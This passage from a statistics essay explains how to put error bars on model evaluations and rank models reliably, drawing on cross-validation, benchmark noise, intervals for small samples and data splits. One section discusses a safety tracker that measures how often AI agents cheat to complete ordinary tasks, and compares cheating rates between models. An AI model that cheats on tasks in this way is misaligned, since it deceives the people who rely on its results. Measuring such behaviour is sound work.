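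R ± 1.96 × √( R(1 − R) / n )

This is the ordinary interval for one trained model tested on n examples, even though k different models made the predictions. On E-DAIC, where n is now 275, an error rate of 20% gives an interval of ±4.7 points, compared with ±10.5 points for the official test set of 56. The standard error of the difference between two algorithms is still √((d − g²)/n). With a disagreement rate d of 20% and a gap g of 3 points, it falls from 6.0 points on the official test set to 2.7.

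The formula requires the algorithm to be *stable*. Replacing one training example and retraining may change the loss on a particular test example, partly because the new model is better or worse overall and partly because it makes different mistakes. Bayle and colleagues require the squared size of the second part of this change to become negligible compared with the variance of a loss divided by n. If it does, the errors from the k models behave almost like independent draws. Many common methods satisfy conditions of this kind, including nearest-neighbour methods and some forms of neural network training.

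The interval is for the average error of the k models trained during the run. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani distinguish two other quantities, the error of one particular model and the average error over all possible training sets. If the 275 interviews are unusually good training data, the k models are better than the algorithm's average, and the interval will be centred on their lower error. Bayle and colleagues leave intervals for the average error over training sets to future work.

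They tested the method on two large data sets, one from particle physics and one on flight delays. They drew 500 samples of each size, ranging from 700 to 11,000 examples, from each data set and used the rest of the data to approximate the true errors. Their intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were narrower than the alternatives. The intervals from the uncorrected t-test on repeated splits missed the true value far too often.

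Weakening the penalty on large weights in a neural network and growing deeper decision trees made the algorithms less stable. Every test except the one on a single split then had too many false positives when comparing two algorithms, although the intervals for each algorithm's own error were still good. Pairing removes much of the other variation, so instability makes up a larger part of what is left, and the test depends more on the assumption of stability. The smallest samples in these experiments were also more than twice the size of E-DAIC, and the theory guarantees correct intervals only as n grows.

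### Two classifiers without an advantage

Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, examined how much the verdict depends on the design of the cross-validation. They used brain scans from three studies. The tasks were to recognise Alzheimer's disease among 444 people, autism among 600, and the sex of 1,000 children aged nine or ten. Each trial went as follows:

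1. Draw a random vector with one number for each brain measurement.
2. In each round of cross-validation, train a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to every measurement.
3. Add the vector to the weights to get one classifier, and subtract it to get the other.
4. Test both on the part of the data set aside in that round.
5. After all rounds, compare the two lists of accuracies with a paired t-test.

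The vector is random, so adding it gives no systematic advantage over subtracting it. Jafrasteh and colleagues ran 100 trials for each design, with 2 to 50 folds and 1 to 10 repetitions.

With the ordinary t-test on the children's scans, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, and going from 2 folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test gave higher P values, but significant results were still most common with many folds and many repetitions.

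These shares are not false-positive rates. The researchers drew the vector once per trial and used it in every round, so one of the two classifiers may really have been better throughout that trial. A test that detects this difference is correct, even if the difference arose by chance. The scans came from 11,725 children, and each trial used 1,000, so the researchers could have used the other 10,725 to check which classifier was better and by how much. Without that check, we can't separate false positives from real differences that arose by chance.

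Some of the increase that remains after the correction is also expected. A single two-fold cross-validation gives only two differences, and a t-test on two differences requires t to exceed 12.7 for significance. With 50 folds and ten repetitions there are 500 differences, and the threshold falls to 1.96. A design with few differences will therefore rarely give a significant result, even when one classifier is much better. But repetitions add no data, so the 49-point rise for the ordinary t-test shows that its result depends on how many repetitions are run.

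In the second half of the study, Jafrasteh and colleagues tested real algorithms, comparing five common classifiers in pairs with 25 cross-validation designs and four significance tests. On the children's scans, the classifiers' average accuracies ranged from 59% to 72%. Every pair differed significantly in at least one of the 100 combinations of design and test, but no pair did in all of them. On the Alzheimer's data, where the five accuracies were within 2 points of one another, some combinations still gave significant results. A researcher who tries several designs can therefore often find one that favours the desired conclusion. Readers will rarely object to the choice, because studies in the PubMed database use every number of folds from 2 to 10.

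The study recommends applying McNemar's test, or DeLong's test for comparing AUCs, to the pooled predictions from one cross-validation. Each person then counts once however many folds there are, and in the experiments the results depended less on the number of folds. The study also suggests deciding in advance how large a gain in accuracy would matter.

### What more splits do buy

The spread over splits is a poor error bar, but averaging over more splits does make the estimate more precise. Eve and colleagues measured this improvement as the *sample gain*, which is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to match the precision of the average over K splits. A gain of 5 means that averaging over repeated splits with 250 test examples each was as precise as one test on 1,250.

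To measure it, they took small study sets from very large data sets and cross-validated on them as an ordinary researcher would. They used the remaining examples, 100,000 or more, to calculate a nearly exact error rate for every trained model. They could then see how far each cross-validation result was from the true error rate, and repeat the process with new study sets.

In simulations with 1,000 training examples per split, using 200 splits gave a sample gain of about 5 for ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and for an ensemble of randomised trees. The gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for regression on randomly generated features. On real images and texts, using 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11.

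The lower figure reflects the size of the data set. If every trained model makes the same mistakes, cross-validation can at most average over the whole data set, which is five times as large as one test set when t is 0.2. Ridge regression comes close to this limit. A neural network makes different mistakes after each training run, so testing the same example with many networks also averages out those differences.

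This suggests a way to predict the gain after only a few splits. Take the examples that two splits both used for testing, and calculate the correlation between the losses of the two trained models on them. Multiplying the average correlation by t gives the *redundancy* ω, and the gain is roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

If the models make identical mistakes, the correlation is 1 and ω is 0.2. The predicted gain is then 4.2 for 20 splits and 4.9 for 200, close to the 4.1 and 4.8 measured for ridge regression. With a correlation of 0.25, ω is 0.05 and the predicted gains are 10.3 and 18.3. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a test example in one split is often a training example in another. In data sets with only 5 to 10 training examples, this overlap made the gains clearly smaller than predicted.

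Eve and colleagues recommend calculating the redundancy after three to five splits. They checked this on 12,150 simulated runs, using a preregistered design. Among the third of runs with the highest redundancy after three splits, none reached a gain of 8 with 20 splits, so stopping early would have lost little. Low redundancy is less informative, since only about a third of the runs that had it reached a gain of 7. The method also needs a metric that is an average over examples, such as accuracy, which rules out AUC and macro-F1.

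Retraining with new seeds on a fixed split gives a much smaller gain than drawing new splits, because it averages out only the errors that change from run to run. In a simulation with 100 training examples, regression on random features had a gain of 2.3 from 20 runs on a fixed split and 9.3 from 20 new splits. Ridge regression, which has no random steps, had a gain of 1.0 on the fixed split and 3.9 with new splits.

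Sample gain compares each score with the true error of the model that received it, so it leaves out how much the models' true errors depend on the data set. A gain of 15 therefore doesn't mean that we know the algorithm's performance 15 times better. Eve and colleagues note that the dependence on the data set accounts for most of τ. The floor that remains after removing it is typically 10 to 1,000 times lower. With more splits, we can learn quite precisely how good the models from these 275 interviews are, but we remain much less certain how good the algorithm would be with another 275.

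### Finding the right order without being able to prove it

Better precision does help to rank algorithms. In one simulation, Eve and colleagues compared three versions of a tree ensemble, with 2, 20 and 200 trees, where more trees are always better. To rank all three correctly 95% of the time, they needed a data set only about a tenth as large with ten splits as with one.

They also compared three neural networks that detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue. With study sets of 800 images, a single split ranked the weakest network below each of the others in about 75% of 50 runs, and the average over 20 splits did so in every run. Yet these two differences were significant under the corrected t-test in only 32% and 26% of the runs. The test detected real differences even less often at other sizes and for other pairs. Of 14 comparisons with a real difference, nine were never significant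 with 20 splits.

The formula for the corrected test explains this. With 20 splits and four times as many training as test examples, the factor in brackets is 1/20 + 1/4 = 0.3. To be significant, the average lead has to be at least 2.09 × √0.3, or about 1.15, times the standard deviation of the lead across splits. With unlimited splits, it would still have to be at least 0.98 times that standard deviation. On small test sets the lead varies a lot from split to split, so few algorithms have a large enough average lead to be significant. The good power that Nadeau and Bengio reported evidently doesn't extend to data sets this small.

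Eve and colleagues describe the test as well calibrated because it rarely gave a significant result when they compared a network with itself on different splits. This check is too easy, because chance features of a data set can't give a network an advantage over itself. The error that τ stands for therefore cancels out, and even the uncorrected t-test should pass. Finding the false-positive rate requires comparing two different algorithms that are equally good on average.

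Their experiment with text shows that repeated splitting can change what a comparison measures as well as its precision. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 examples to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Across 1,000 trained versions of each, BERT was more accurate by about half a point on average. It ranked first in only 24% of 50 runs when they used a single split, and in 56% when they averaged over 20 splits.

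The improvement is statistically significant, but 56% is barely better than chance, and the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%. The small test set was not why the single split gave the wrong ranking. With larger test sets, a single split was less likely to put BERT first, doing so 18% of the time or less. XLM-RoBERTa did better on most splits but occasionally failed to learn the task, and these failures pulled its average below BERT's. A single split usually shows which model wins in a typical run, and a larger test set shows that more clearly, whereas an average over 20 splits includes some of the failures.

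Someone who can recognise a failed training run and start again may prefer XLM-RoBERTa, but for someone who has to use the result of a single run, the average score is the better guide, and it slightly favours BERT. BERT's lead was barely significant even with all the trained models and 600,000 reviews for testing (P = 0.037). When the models had only 1,000 training examples, BERT led by about 3 points, and 20 splits found the correct order in 78% of runs, compared with 68% for one split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

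### What no test can do without assumptions

Each new test example is an independent observation of a trained model, so the coin-toss test requires little more than a random sample. An independent observation of a learning algorithm requires an entirely new training set as well as at least one new test example. Fuchs and colleagues point out that a data set contains very few such observations, and that a t-test restricted to them would have very little power. If each training set has 220 interviews, the 275 interviews contain only one such observation.

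Any method that extracts more information from the data has to assume that we can learn something about unseen training sets from results on overlapping ones. We can see why by comparing two hypothetical algorithms. The sturdy one is 2 points more accurate than a baseline on every training set. The fragile one produces exactly the same models unless the training set contains a certain rare kind of interview, in which case its model is 20 points less accurate than the baseline.

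If one interview in 1,000 is the rare kind, about 20% of training sets with 220 interviews contain at least one. On average, the fragile algorithm is then more than 2 points worse than the baseline. But 76% of data sets with 275 interviews contain no rare interviews, and on those the fragile and sturdy algorithms give identical results on every possible split.

Any test that trains the algorithms only on the available interviews, and wrongly declares an algorithm better than the baseline at most 5% of the time, can declare the fragile algorithm better on at most 5% of all data sets. That means at most 0.05/0.76, or 6.6%, of the data sets without the rare interviews. The same limit holds for the sturdy algorithm on those data sets, because the test cannot distinguish the two. On such data sets, the test will therefore nearly always miss the sturdy algorithm's real improvement, however many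 splits it uses.

The example is extreme, and an evaluator may have good reason to think an algorithm isn't so fragile. Running it with new seeds will eventually reveal failures caused by unlucky starting weights. But the fragile algorithm would pass any stability check on a data set without the rare interviews, so confidence that an algorithm is stable has to come from knowledge of how it works or from other data.

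## How far can language models be ranked on a few dozen questions?

If the models aren't retrained for each test, the choice of training data adds no uncertainty to the comparison. But if a model samples its words at random, its score depends both on which questions are in the test and on which answers it gives. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that evaluators often treat a model as if it always gave the same answer to a given question.

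### Question noise and answer noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the two kinds of noise as separate terms. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. The question variance V_Q measures how much pᵢ differs from one question to another. The answer variance V_A is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to question i. If the test has n questions and the model answers each of them K times, the variance of its average score is

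V_Q / n + V_A / (nK)

Adding questions to the test reduces both terms, but collecting more answers to the same questions reduces only the answer noise. Even unlimited answers would leave the question noise at V_Q/n, because they would give us the exact pᵢ for every question in the test but no information about questions outside it.

V_Q and V_A add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy on the population. With one answer per question, the formula therefore gives the usual p(1 − p)/n, which already includes both kinds of noise.

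In Miller's worked example, the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_Q is 1/12 and V_A is 1/6. A test of 30 questions then has the following errors.

| Answers per question | Answer noise alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 8 | 2.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 32 | 1.3 points | 5.4 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points |

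The first few repetitions of each question make a model's score much more precise, but repetitions beyond about eight add little. For the same total number of answers, using more questions gives a more precise score than repeating the same ones. Ten answers to each of 30 questions give a standard error of 5.8 points, while one answer to each of 300 questions gives 2.9.

How much it helps to ask the same questions again depends on the model. If the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, V_A is zero and asking again adds no information. If every question is equally hard for the model, V_Q is zero and repeating a question helps as much as asking a new one.

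Repeating each question matters more when we compare two models. Some questions are hard for both, so part of the question noise cancels in the difference between their scores, but the random variation in their answers is independent and adds up. Suppose each model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. On 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is 11.8 points with one answer per question and 5.6 points with 32 answers.

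### Thirty competition problems

Researchers often test language models' mathematical reasoning on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students with 30 problems a year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine small open models on AIME 2024 and two other sets of problems, using 20 different random seeds for each model. A single model's scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, and the spread was widest on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

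Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations. But the score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure must be a wider measure of spread, perhaps the gap between the best and worst runs. Twenty runs with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 15 points.

Seed noise is much smaller in papers that average many answers per question. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 runs, with eight answers per AIME 2024 problem in each run. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 answers per problem, but from only three seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that four models' AIME scores changed by 0 to 1.4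 points when each model was run twice under identical conditions, with 64 answers per problem.

These results are consistent with the larger spread in the older study. Multiplying each standard deviation by √K undoes the averaging over K answers, which gives a spread for a single answer per problem of 5.7 points in the run by Xu, Lan and colleagues and 4 to 7 points for Gkountouras and colleagues. The models' answers vary about as much as those in the older study, but the researchers averaged away more of the randomness. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for this reason.

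Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, so a paper that reports one point of seed noise can still have an error several times as large. Gkountouras and colleagues report both kinds of noise for a model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on its own most frequent answers to 339 mathematics problems, none of them from AIME. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 32.5% and the retrained one 41.7%. If we count only the variation between seeds, the 95% interval for this 9.2-point lead is about 7 to 11 points. When they resampled the problems by bootstrap, the interval was 2.8 to 16.7 points.

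The gain is significant either way, but smaller gains may not be. A version of the model trained on 83 problems from another competition led the original by 2.5 points on AIME 2025, but the bootstrap interval for that lead, −1.9 to 6.8, includes zero. On 29 problems from the 2026 competition, the model trained on 339 problems scored 35.9% and the original 36.1%, so the earlier lead of 9.2 points was gone. If the standard error was about the same in both years, the leads in the two years are 1.9 standard errors apart, and the choice of problems could just about explain the change.

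Seed noise is the right error bar for a claim about accuracy on only those 30 problems, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. A claim that one model is better at competition mathematics in general needs the wider interval.

Gkountouras and colleagues report ten comparisons on the 30 problems of AIME, with interval widths that correspond to standard errors of 1.3 to 3.7 points. To be detected with 80% power, a true gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which is about 4 to 10 points in these comparisons. All ten are between versions of the same model, which mostly fail on the same problems. For less closely related models, the standard error of 5.6 points in the example above would require a gap of about 16 points.

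Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested several models that other groups had made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The improvements on AIME 2024 were within the range of scores that the original model reached with different seeds. This is a good reason to distrust a gain measured in a single run, but it is weaker evidence against a gain averaged over many runs, because an average of 64 runs varies only an eighth as much as one run.

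### Removing the noise in the wrong way

Miller advises against trying to get rid of answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable word. If the probability of a correct answer on true-or-false questions is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model at temperature zero is always right where that probability was above one half and always wrong elsewhere. V_A falls to zero, but V_Q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. On 30 questions, the standard error is therefore still 9.1 points, the same as with one random answer per question. Comparing different seeds would make the error look like zero, because every seed gives the same score.

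Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the score. If a model's probabilities of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its accuracy is 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero, so the test no longer measures the model that people will use. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends recording the probability it gives to the correct option, which has the same effect as asking the question an unlimited number of times. For other questions, the model has to answer several times at its normal temperature.

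The repeated answers also need different seeds. Zhu and colleagues asked every question 16 times with one fixed seed, then did the same with 15 other seeds. The averages differed far more between seeds than between two ordinary runs with 64 freshly seeded answers, presumably because answers with the same seed are largely copies of one another.

Some score differences come from the test setup rather than from chance. Zhu and colleagues found that AIME scores changed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the problems that treat the figures differently. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, moving the correct option to a different position usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME score vary by up to 8 points across five computer systems. Collecting more answers to each question does not correct these effects, which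 matter most when someone ranks models by scores copied from different papers.

### Intervals for a few questions

Suppose a model answers each of 50 questions once and gets 49 right. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 50), or 2.0 points, and a confidence interval from 94.1% to 101.9%. Both ends of this interval are wrong, and the upper end is impossible because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

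The formula uses the observed score in place of the unknown accuracy. When the score is near 100%, this makes the error look too small, because a model that made hardly any mistakes probably scored above its true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 49 of 50 questions right 3.4% of the time. That is more than the 2.5% a 95% interval allows on each side, so the interval for a score of 49 should include 90%.

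The bootstrap has the same weakness. It can only redraw the one mistake in the data, and its interval runs from 94% to 100%. If a model makes no mistakes, neither does any resample, and both methods give an interval from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 questions right 36% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval excludes the true accuracy at least that often.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated data. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On the smaller tests, normal and bootstrap intervals both contained it well under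 95% of the time.

There are better intervals that are just as easy to compute. The *Wilson interval* contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself would imply. For an observed score s on n questions, with z = 1.96, its ends are

( s + z²/(2n) ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Another method assumes that every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the test. After c correct answers out of n, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + n − c, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial probabilities directly, as in the calculation with 90% above.

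| Method | 95% interval for 49 of 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 94.1% to 101.9% |
| Bootstrap | 94% to 100% |
| Exact | 89.4% to 99.95% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Beta distribution | 89.6% to 99.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. The choice between the three hardly matters here. The simulations somewhat favoured the Beta interval, since the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that it assumes. With other distributions, the Beta interval still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

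Ranking two models requires a direct comparison as well as good intervals. If one model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, the coin-toss test finds it significantly better than a rival only if the rival answers 43 or fewer correctly. Even when every disagreement favors the leader, it takes six to bring the P value below 0.05, and a rival that shares the leader's one mistake and makes six more scores 43. Fifty questions that are this easy for the best models therefore can't rank them.

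### Questions that come in groups

The intervals in the table assume independent questions with one answer each. Repeated answers break this assumption, because 32 answers to each of 30 questions are not 960 independent observations. Pooling them in Miller's example would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the correct 5.4.

Different questions can be related in the same way. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has several questions on each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. The calculation subtracts the average score from the score on each question, adds up the differences within each group of related questions, and squares each group's sum. The standard error is the square root of the total of these squares,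 divided by the number of questions. If the differences within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

Miller applied both formulas to real results from Anthropic's models. The last column of the table converts the clustered error into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
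|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

RACE-H is also a reading test with several questions per passage, but grouping the questions by passage hardly changes the error there, so we can't predict the size of the correction from the number of groups alone. These errors are for one model's score. When two models are compared, the same calculation uses the difference between their scores on each question, and the correction may be much smaller if a hard passage is hard for both.

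The clustered standard error is also unreliable when there are only a few groups, so Bowyer and colleagues propose a *Beta-binomial model* for this case. Each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution around the language model's overall accuracy, and the number of correct answers in the group is then binomial. A second parameter sets how much the groups differ. The computer draws many possible pairs of overall accuracy and second parameter, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and calculates the interval from the weighted accuracies.

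In simulations with few questions, only this method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should. But the simulated data followed the model that the method assumes, and real groups may not. The model also suits repeated answers to the same question, with each question treated as a group and its answers as the members.

### Twenty-five scenarios

Tests of AI agents often have few tasks and several runs of each. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios belong to 11 environments and each variant of a scenario runs five times, so each model has at least 125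 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon's was 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 62.8%.

An agent that finds a forbidden shortcut in one run may well find it again in the next, so five runs of one scenario are like five answers to the same question. A claim about ordinary tasks in general is therefore based on a sample of 25 tasks. Each bootstrap resample should draw 25 scenarios with replacement, include all the runs of each scenario drawn, and use the same scenarios for every model.

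The choice of unit could decide whether Astra's lead over Neon is significant. The gap is 7.2 points, equivalent to 1.8 scenarios. If each model's chance of cheating were the same in every scenario, the standard error of the gap with 125 runs would be about 2.6 points, and the lead would be clearly significant. But Neon would also reach 8.0% by cheating in every run of two scenarios and in none of the others. If cheating were that concentrated, the standard error could be as high as 5.8 points, and the lead would not be significant.

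This bootstrap needs each model's rate in each scenario. The average rates aren't enough, because they are the same in both cases. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they don't end up in training data, but a table of rates for numbered scenarios wouldn't reveal them.

Averages alone can show that a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Each model's rate in a scenario must lie between 0 and 100%, which limits how much the difference between two models can vary across scenarios. The gap between Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is 55 points, more than four times its standard error, which is at most about 13 points. However, scenarios from the same environment may resemble each other. If they were exact copies, there would be only 11 independent cases, and the gap could be as little as 2.8 standard errors, assuming environments of equal size. These calculations also treat the scenarios as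 a random sample of tasks, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, and another team might have thought of different temptations.

### Small subsets of large benchmarks

Some evaluators use few questions by choice, because running a large benchmark on every new model is expensive. A *micro-benchmark* is a small subset meant to give the same ranking as the full set. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores have to be for a micro-benchmark to rank them in the same order as the full benchmark. They took the stored answers of several hundred models to four benchmarks, chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions by various methods, and checked which pairs of models kept their order.

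Their measure is the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset puts the better model first at least 80% of the time. This is a much easier target than a significant result with 80% power. If the lead measured on a subset is roughly normally distributed, getting the order right 80% of the time requires a gap of 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a significant result with 80% power.

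Careful question selection can help a great deal when a test has very few questions. One method, Anchor Points, groups questions on which earlier models' results rose and fell together, then takes one from the middle of each group to represent it. With the best method for each benchmark, ten questions were enough to rank models 3 points apart on MMLU, while ten random questions needed a gap of 20 points. The gap had to be 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro (MMLU's harder successor), 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and 6.5 on GPQA.

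The advantage disappears as the subset grows. From about 250 questions, or 200 on the smaller GPQA, random selection was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could order models 2 points apart. This is close to the gap of 0.84 × √(0.2/250), or 2.4 points, that the formula for random samples requires when the disagreement rate is 0.2. At 1,000 questions, Anchor Points became the worst method. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of its groups then contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of all the questions, so some selected questions had to represent far more questions than others.

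How much a gap of a few points matters depends on how close the models' scores are. Yauney and colleagues looked separately at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order two models, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 questions, most methods could order models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to order. The top model was easier to place than those in the middle. With 25 questions, two thirds of its comparisons had gaps above the minimum needed, compared with a third for a model in the middle.

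Kendall's tau can differ widely between benchmarks even when the chosen questions separate models about equally well. Ten questions chosen by Anchor Points gave a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, although the smallest accuracy gap at which they could rank two models was about the same on both, at 6 to 6.5 points. The likely reason is that accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so far more pairs of models were close together on GPQA.

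The good results with ten questions also depend on how the questions were chosen, which was by using the results of 300 earlier models on the benchmark. This works only if the same questions are hard for new models. An evaluator who has written 30 new questions has no earlier results to use, so their scores will have the error of a random sample.

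## Does the ranking hold on new data?

A bootstrap or a new split shows how a ranking varies among samples from the same population. New data may come from a population with a different mix of cases, which can change the ranking in ways that resampling the original data would not reveal.

### Two groups with opposite leaders

Suppose half of the population belongs to a group in which classifier A is 10 points more accurate than B, and the other half to a group in which A is 4 points less accurate. A's overall lead is then 3 points. If people from A's better group make up a share w of the test set, A's expected lead in points is

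10w − 4(1 − w) = 14w − 4

This reaches zero when w is 4/14, or about 29%. In a random sample of 56 people, w has a standard error of √(0.25/56), or 6.7 percentage points, so 29% is 3.2 standard errors below the expected 50%. About one in a thousand random samples would contain 16 or fewer people from the group. An evaluator who finds only 11 of them among the 56 should suspect a problem with recruitment before attributing the result to chance.

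B may still score higher on a random sample because A happens to misclassify more of these 56 people. With a disagreement rate of 20%, the standard error of A's lead is 6.0 points. Random variation in the mix of groups contributes little to this error. On its own, it moves the lead by 14 × 0.067, or 0.9 points.

Biased recruitment can distort the ranking much more. If only 20% of the people a clinic recruits come from the group where A does better, B is expected to lead by 1.2 points. With 56,000 people recruited this way, the standard error is 0.2 points, so B's lead would look beyond doubt. Every bootstrap resample and every random split would also contain about 20% from that group, so B would win nearly all of them.

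If an evaluator has recorded each person's group and knows that the two groups are equally large in the population, they can correct the bias by computing A's lead in each group and averaging the two leads with equal weight. With 11 people from one group and 45 from the other, this raises the standard error from 6.0 to 7.4 points. The correction is impossible if the sample has nobody from one of the groups.

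### The dispute over random splits

Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits over a single standard one, based on their experiment with part-of-speech taggers. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits make models look better than they are. They trained one model for each of seven language tasks and compared its results on random splits with those on new samples of text from similar sources, such as tweets from a later day or articles from another news agency.

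They also tried *adversarial splits*, in which the test examples are as unlike the training examples as possible. The table shows error reductions for four of the tasks. An error reduction is the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids.

| Task | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
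| Classifying news headlines | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

Random splits overestimated performance in all seven tasks, and even adversarial splits did so in four. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent test sets or, if that isn't possible, several deliberately biased splits.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores, not rankings. If random splits inflate every model's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and an experiment with one model per task can't show whether they do. Søgaard and colleagues report a single comparison of ranks, between their tagger with and without a layer that chooses all the labels in a sentence jointly. On random splits, the tagger was better with the layer (0.962 against 0.952), but on the new articles it was significantly better without it (0.930 against 0.927). This reversal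 shows that a ranking from random splits can mislead, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

The two sides are also concerned with different populations of text. Random splits of the Wall Street Journal show which tagger is better on similar text, while Søgaard and colleagues want to know which is better on any text that a user would expect a tagger to handle. Their new articles were fairly similar to the treebank. A simple classifier could tell them apart from the treebank's development section with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for telling apart the treebank's own development and test sections.

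Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, examined scores and ranks separately. They tested three neural networks and an older statistical model on dividing words into meaningful parts (avocados into avocado + s) in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a stand-in for new data. They split the rest into training and test parts, trained all four models, and checked whether the ranking on the test part matched the ranking on the new data. They made both splits in two ways, at random and adversarially.

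| Choice of new data | Split of the remaining words | Best model's F1 on the test part | Best model's F1 on the new data | Same ranking on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 91.5% |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 | 90.3% |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 | 78.7% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 | 75.8% |

When the new data differed from the old, random splits overestimated the score by 15 points and adversarial splits by 8, which supports Søgaard and colleagues. Despite this larger error, rankings from random splits held on the new data at least as well as rankings from adversarial splits.

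These rankings were fairly easy to reproduce. The best model led by about 12 points, and the new words came from the same sources as the old ones. Liu and Dorr also counted two rankings as the same if they differed only in the order of the second and third models, whose scores were often very close. They don't extend their conclusion to other tasks.

An adversarial split is more useful as a stress test than as an estimate of performance on new data. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022) points out that results from adversarial splits are arguably not comparable with those from random splits, because adversarial splits make the test set as different from the training set as possible. They show which model performs best on unfamiliar cases, but real new data may be unfamiliar in other ways.

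### One person on both sides of a split

Random splits cause a more basic problem when several examples come from the same person. Researchers often cut interviews into turns or short segments. If each interview yields 20 segments and a random 20% of all segments go into the test set, 99% of the people have segments in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well by recognising a person's voice or manner of speaking and giving the label it learned for that person, which doesn't help with a new patient.

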